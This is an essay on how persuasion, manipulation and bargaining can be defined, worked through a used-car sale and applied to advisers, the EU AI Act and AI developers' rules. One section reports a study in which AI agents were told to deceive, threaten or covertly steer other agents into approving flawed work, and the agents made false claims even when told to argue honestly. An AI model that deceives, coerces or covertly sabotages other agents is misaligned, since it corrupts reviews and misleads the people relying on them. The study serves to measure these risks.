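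A definition based on process avoids this and also covers attempts that fail, but it relies on judgements about tactics, and even experts often disagree about those. Their disagreement is a reason to report how much people's beliefs changed alongside any count of tactics. A legal ban can reasonably require serious harm as well, because lawmakers have to decide which manipulation is worth punishing.

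## What the definitions change for advisers and negotiators

An adviser seldom has to manipulate a client to change his mind, because he has asked for her opinion and probably means to rely on it. That makes advice an awkward case for any rule about persuasion. Suppose the buyer asks an adviser what the gearbox report means. She reads it, sees that it is favourable and tells him so. He trusts her, and his credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, as she knew it would. Under the knowledge condition she has persuaded him, which implies that most competent advisers persuade their clients several times a day.

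### A mechanic and a broker

Under the intention condition, whether an adviser's words count as persuasion depends on why she spoke. For example, a mechanic charges a car buyer 200 for an opinion, whatever it is. A broker charges him nothing but collects 420 from the seller if he buys the car for 8,400. Each would pay 10 to avoid explaining the report.

The broker passes the counterfactual test for speaking in order to convince the buyer, because speaking is worth 410 to her but silence would be worth 420 if he were going to be convinced anyway. A mechanic who cares only about her fee would speak even then, because she has to give an opinion to earn it. For her, the buyer's new belief is a side effect, as it was for the seller in case 1.

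But suppose the mechanic also likes her clients to get things right, and values this one believing what the report supports at 50. Speaking is now worth 240 to her. Silence would be worth more (250) only if both the fee and his belief were guaranteed, so she intended both. She counts as a persuader, like the doctor with the test result, while the indifferent mechanic doesn't, which is a strange way to sort advisers. To exempt both the doctor and this mechanic, a rule has to use the stricter version, in which a persuader wants the claim believed whether or not it is true.

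| Does she persuade him? | Mechanic who wants only the fee | Mechanic who wants him to be right | Broker who wants the sale regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intention | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intention, whether or not the claim is true | No | No | Yes |
| Effect only | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Even the strict version doesn't correspond exactly to who pays. A broker might refuse to recommend a bad car despite the commission, and a mechanic might favor the seller because they are brothers.

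### Rules that ban, disclose or limit persuasion

If a regulator banned persuasion as the knowledge condition defines it, the mechanic could not legally read out the report. An adviser could avoid the ban by never finding out whether clients believed her, because she could then say she didn't know they would. Under an effect-only ban, an adviser would break the law if a trusting client believed her but not if a stubborn client dismissed the same words, and she would learn which only after speaking. A ban based on strict intention would apply to the broker even if she only described a true report accurately.

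Banning the commission avoids these problems, because nobody has to ask what an adviser knew or wanted in a particular conversation. British regulators did this for retail investment advice from the end of 2012, barring product providers from paying advisers commission on new sales. Such a rule uses the incentive as a proxy for the intention, so it misses an adviser who wants to sway the client for another reason, such as being the seller's brother.

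Disclosure is a milder remedy, but its effect depends on what the adviser discloses. Suppose the mechanic recommends a car only if its report is favourable. Her recommendation is then as informative as the report and raises the buyer's credence that the car is sound to 0.8. The broker recommends every car with a favourable report and half of those with unfavourable ones, so she recommends 90 per cent of sound cars and 60 per cent of unsound ones. Her recommendation has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, so it should raise his credence to 0.6. He will then pay up to 7,600, which is less than the seller will accept. If he trusted the broker's recommendation as much as the mechanic's, he would pay up to 8,800.

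A buyer who knows about the commission and how brokers respond to it can discount the advice by the right amount. A notice saying "this adviser engages in persuasion" would be useless to him under the knowledge or effect-only definition, because the mechanic would have to display it too. But once the commission is disclosed, even an honest broker loses the sale unless she can show him the report itself.

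A limit on how far an adviser may change a client's belief would be perverse. If the limit were 0.2, she could share a weak report that raised his confidence from 0.5 to 0.6, but not the standard report, which would raise it to 0.8. A limit on hours of sales pressure makes more sense, because it restricts the seller's method without keeping good evidence from the client.

### Differences of opinion and differences of interest

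Unlike the mechanic and her client, the buyer and the seller are in conflict over the price of the car. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classify conversations by how they start and what they are for. A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinions, and its purpose is to resolve it by argument. A negotiation starts from a conflict of interests, and its purpose is to reach a deal that both sides can accept.

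Conceding also means something different in the two types of dialogue. Someone who concedes a point in a persuasion dialogue accepts that it is true, or at least that he can no longer deny it, whereas a seller who takes 200 off the price hasn't accepted that she was wrong about what the car is worth. Nor can a buyer sensibly offer to believe that the gearbox is sound in exchange for a discount. Real conversations move between the two types, as when a seller stops haggling, produces a report and then goes back to the price.

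Burnell and Reeve separate persuasion from bargaining by who controls the consequences, so the friend who threatens to end a friendship with a smoker isn't persuading him. A man who says "If you do not give me water, I shall die" is trying to persuade, because he isn't choosing to die. A factory owner is bargaining when he tells workers that he will close the plant for good, out of spite, if they strike.

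Control can be hard to establish. In another of their examples, a minister warns workers in a nationalised industry that a pay rise won by striking will lead to redundancies. He can present these as the natural result of a bigger wage bill, but the workers may hear a threat, because the government could prevent the redundancies by raising its subsidy. Burnell and Reeve accept that people will contest such cases. On their reading, John Stuart Mill would have called the smoker's friend a persuader, because Mill thought losing other people's company was a natural consequence of a man's private faults.

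Bargaining must also involve the interests of at least one side, whereas two people in a debating society can try to persuade each other with nothing at stake. This second difference is less useful for classifying sales talk, because somebody always has an interest in the sale.

### A report, a warranty and a rival buyer

The seller of the car can improve her chances in three different ways. One is to show the buyer the favourable report, which raises his credence to 0.8 and the most he will pay from 7,000 to 8,800.

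Suppose instead that she has no report, but promises to pay him 3,000 if the gearbox turns out to be faulty. The car is now worth 7,000 to him in the bad case rather than 4,000, so his limit is

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × 7,000 = 8,500

His credence in the gearbox is still 0.5. She has made a sale possible without changing his mind about the car.

Or suppose he has seen the report, guesses that she would take 8,000 and offers that. She replies that somebody else has offered 8,500. He still has the same opinion of the gearbox and would still pay up to 8,800, but he has changed his mind about her alternatives.

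| | Credence that the gearbox is sound | Most he will pay | Thinks she has another buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 7,000 | No |
| Report | 0.8 | 8,800 | No |
| Warranty, no report | 0.5 | 8,500 | No |
| Report, then a claimed rival offer | 0.8 | 8,800 | Yes |

The warranty does change one of his beliefs, because he now expects 3,000 if the gearbox fails. She knew he would believe this and wanted him to. If p is the claim that he will get the money, the offer counts as persuasion under all three definitions. A definition that excludes offers needs something like Burnell and Reeve's condition about control. Her promise makes it true that she owes him the money, but the gearbox was already sound or faulty before anyone showed him a report.

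He also has to trust her to pay. If he thinks there is only an even chance that she will, the warranty adds 750 to his limit instead of 1,500. He would then pay at most 7,750, so there is no sale. If she convinces him that she keeps her promises, she has persuaded him of something as part of the bargain. Burnell and Reeve describe the same thing with threats, where B acts because A has persuaded him that the threat is real, but A hasn't persuaded him to act.

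The offer may also be evidence about the gearbox. A seller who knew it was faulty would expect to pay out the 3,000, so she would need at least 11,000 for the car, more than it could be worth to the buyer. A seller who knew it was sound would expect to pay nothing. If the buyer is sure that the seller knows the truth and will keep her promise, he should conclude that the gearbox is sound, and his limit rises to 10,000.

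Most sellers know less than that. Suppose they offer the warranty on 60 per cent of sound cars and 30 per cent of unsound ones. The offer then doubles the buyer's odds that the car is sound, so his credence rises to two-thirds and his limit to 9,000. If the law required the same warranty on every car, his limit would rise only to 8,500, because the warranty would still promise him money but would give him no evidence about this gearbox.

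The claim about a rival buyer needs more scrutiny, because the seller loses nothing by making it. If the buyer holds out at 8,000, he gains 800 if there is no rival and nothing if there is one. If he matches 8,500, he gains 300 either way. So he should match only if his credence in the rival is at least 5/8. If his credence starts at 1/4, the claim raises it that far only if a seller with a rival buyer is at least five times as likely to make it as a seller without one. If she would make the claim whether or not there was a rival, he should ignore it.

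If the rival buyer is real, telling the buyer about him is persuasion by Burnell and Reeve's test, because the seller doesn't control what other people offer. If the rival has had the car inspected, his offer is also evidence about the gearbox. Implying that she will sell to the rival unless the buyer matches his price is bargaining. If the seller invented the rival, she is lying, and Burnell and Reeve would be inclined to call that manipulation.

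### Bluffing about a minimum price

The seller could instead say that she won't take less than 8,600, although she would take 8,000. This is a lie by Sobel's definition, because she believes what she is saying is false. Many negotiators would resist the label because everybody expects such claims in a negotiation. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to third parties, but under the official comment on the rule, statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact.

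The custom of overstating one's minimum is a fair defence when both sides know it. If every seller adds 600 to her true minimum, an experienced buyer subtracts 600, and her bluff neither persuades nor deceives him about what she will take. A first-time buyer who believes her pays up to 600 more than he had to. She has deceived him and, if she could tell he was a novice, has also persuaded him under all three definitions.

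Unlike her claim about a rival buyer, the seller can make her claim about her minimum true. If she says 8,600 and then turns down 8,500, the buyer who believed she would refuse was right, even though she would rather have had the money. Her statement falsely reports what she wants, but it is also a threat to walk away, which she can carry out. Bluffing about a minimum is therefore harder to classify and to prove than inventing a buyer.

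It can also go wrong. If she had said 9,000 and he had believed her, he would have left, and they would have lost a deal worth 800 to the two of them combined.

### Influence between AI agents

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, tested what happens when AI agents argue with, lie to or threaten one another. They consider only deliberate influence, so their definitions require intention, and they divide it by how it works. In persuasion, the target takes in information, arguments or framings and comes to prefer the requested action. In deception, the influencer gives the target false information. In coercion, the influencer threatens or imposes penalties, and the target acts to avoid them.

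Dividing influence by process avoids the question of whether an AI agent can be aware of an attempt to influence it, or has any autonomy to lose. Under this scheme a successful lie is never persuasion, though it can be under the definitions based on knowledge, intention and effect. The scheme also has no obvious place for an offer such as the warranty, which is neither a falsehood nor a threat.

In three of the five settings, one agent asked another to approve something that a careful reviewer would reject. One example was a draft paper on impulsiveness in dogs that left out an analysis the research plan required, yet stated that nothing had departed from the plan. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took turns as the influencer, and three as the reviewer. The influencer was told to persuade, deceive or make coercive threats. For comparison, it was sometimes told only to present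 the proposal and accept the decision. For coercion, it also had tools that let it, for example, file reports against the reviewer or put a named person's career at risk.

| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs | Rise in approvals, runs that followed the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 18.9 points | 17.7 points |
| Deceive | 31.2 points | 35.5 points |
| Coerce | 5.7 points | 15.0 points |

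Part of each rise may come from persistence, because an influencer could keep trying after a rejection, but the comparison runs stopped at the first decision.

The three processes overlapped despite the instructions. Agents told to persuade were also told not to make anything up, but 57 per cent of their conversations contained a false claim, and these conversations produced 62 per cent of their approvals. The rise is about the same when these conversations are excluded. This suggests honest argument works too, but conversations without false claims may differ from the rest in other ways.

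It was also hard to tell what the agents believed. For the narrower analysis of deception, Smith and colleagues counted a false claim only if the agent admitted afterwards to having said something it believed false. Among agents that had made false claims, the share that admitted it ranged from 18 per cent for one model to 100 per cent for another, so the count depends on how readily agents admit deception as well as how often they deceive. In the code reviews, agents also asserted things they had no way of knowing, such as which traffic would reach the software. The scoring didn't count these claims as false, because nothing in the documents contradicted them.

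Coercion was the hardest to identify. By definition it works through the wish to avoid a bad consequence, but no reviewer gave a threat as its reason for approving. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats and won approval in 18 per cent of its coercion runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made threats in 98 per cent of its runs and won approval no more often. Perhaps the arguments that came with the threats convinced the reviewer, so agents that were trying to coerce ended up persuading. Or the reviewer may have given in to the threats and used the arguments as a respectable excuse. We can't tell which from the reviewer's stated reasons.

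In the fourth setting, two assistants negotiated a one-hour meeting for their employers. Each employer's one preferred hour was already booked in the other's calendar, and only one hour was free for both. An assistant scored 1 for its employer's preferred hour, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an hour its employer had already booked or for no meeting. When both negotiated fairly, the first assistant got its employer's preferred hour in 2.7 per cent of runs.

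| First assistant told to | Got its preferred hour | No meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

(The coercion runs allowed eight messages instead of twelve, so a few more of them might have ended in agreement.)

If all the other persuasion runs ended at the compromise, the assistant's average score was about 0.51, which is hardly better than compromising every time. The assistant told to persuade was also told to hold out for its preferred hour, and many negotiations failed because it turned down a compromise. In Walton and Krabbe's terms, much of what it did was negotiation, like that of the seller who insists on 9,000 and loses the buyer.

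Deception helped because it usually led to a deal. An assistant that falsely says its employer is busy all morning is using the same tactic as the seller who invents a rival buyer. The assistant's lie helps for a different reason, though, because an employer who gives way loses an hour that was already booked.

The last setting tested only persuasion. Two research agents shared a forum, and one had a hidden aim of steering the other towards an unproductive line of work. The share of runs in which the other agent changed direction rose by 21 percentage points. As in the other settings, Smith and colleagues measured what the target did rather than what it believed.

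### The European Union's ban

The EU's ban on manipulative AI would not directly protect those reviewers and research agents, because it concerns the behaviour of people. The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* break it into conditions that must all be met. Someone must market or use an AI system that deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. This must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

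The first test is therefore process, since influence of any strength breaks the rule only if it uses one of the listed techniques. Either an intention to distort behaviour or the effect of distorting it meets the second test. Even when the intention is present, the rule also requires harm or the likelihood of it, so the outcome still depends on likely effects.

The European Commission reads "purposefully" as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to undermine free choice, including ones that a system picked up from its training data without anyone intending it. Its example is a wellbeing chatbot that is meant to encourage healthy habits but pushes some users into dangerous amounts of exercise. Incidental behaviour falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A chatbot that makes up facts by mistake may also fall outside it if the provider has warned users, built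 in safeguards and kept the chatbot out of sensitive settings such as health care.

Knowledge matters only in a weaker form, as the foreseeability of harm rather than of belief change. When the European Commission assesses whether harm was reasonably likely, it considers whether the provider or user could reasonably have foreseen it, regardless of whether anyone did.

The EU AI Act doesn't cover a change of belief that leads to no decision. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected to the draft's focus on behaviour, arguing that a system could escape regulation if it changed people's preferences now and their actions much later. The final text still refers to behaviour.

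The European Commission contrasts manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which it describes mainly by how a system persuades. The system may appeal to reason and emotion, but it explains its objectives and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people judge that information for themselves. The system's aims also matter, because persuasion is supposed to inform and convince, to the benefit of both sides.

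This is a high standard. The broker would have to mention her commission, and a seller who bluffed about her minimum would fail. But failing it doesn't make a practice illegal, because the ban still requires significant harm. The European Commission says a chatbot using subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking would not be covered. Like the friend who exaggerates the surgeon's figures out of concern, the chatbot may manipulate people, but for their good. Much ordinary selling falls short of the standard for lawful persuasion without being banned, and other laws govern it. The guidelines are not binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) makes clear, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

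### Developers' rules and a program that sells cars

AI developers also write rules for their models. In its published Model Spec, OpenAI says it wants its models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid "steering users with an agenda". Having an agenda is close to the strict version of the intention condition. A model that explains a gearbox report knows the user will believe it, but has no agenda if it would have explained an unfavourable report just as readily.

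Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, focuses more on how persuasion is done. Under it, Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. By that standard, a seller can properly cite a warranty as a reason to buy a car, but not the prospect of a bargain as a reason to believe that its gearbox is sound.

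| | What decides |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Process, then intention or effect, then actual or likely harm |
| "Lawful persuasion" in the guidelines | Process, with some weight on aims and benefits |
| OpenAI's rule | Intention |
| Anthropic's rule | Process |
| Smith and colleagues' categories | Intention for influence in general, process for each kind |

None of these applies to a speaker merely because she knew that someone's beliefs would change.

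Suppose a dealership uses an AI model to talk to customers, and the model acts like the seller in case 5, showing the favourable report and withholding the other. The agenda is the dealer's, not the model's. OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models override most of its guidelines, within limits it sets for everyone, so a rule about the model's own agenda may not stop a dealer from giving the model an agenda. A rule about process covers this case better, because hiding the second report misleads the buyer whether the dealer or the model chose to do it.

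Under the AI Act, the model may be using a deceptive technique, because misleading information counts as well as false information. If the gearbox is faulty and the buyer pays 8,400, he has lost 4,400. It isn't clear that this is "significant" harm, although the European Commission would consider how many other buyers the model had misled. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices offers him an easier route. It treats accurate information as misleading if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the buyer's decision. The directive doesn't require significant harm, and the authorities need only show that the practice was likely to make an average consumer buy something he otherwise wouldn't have.
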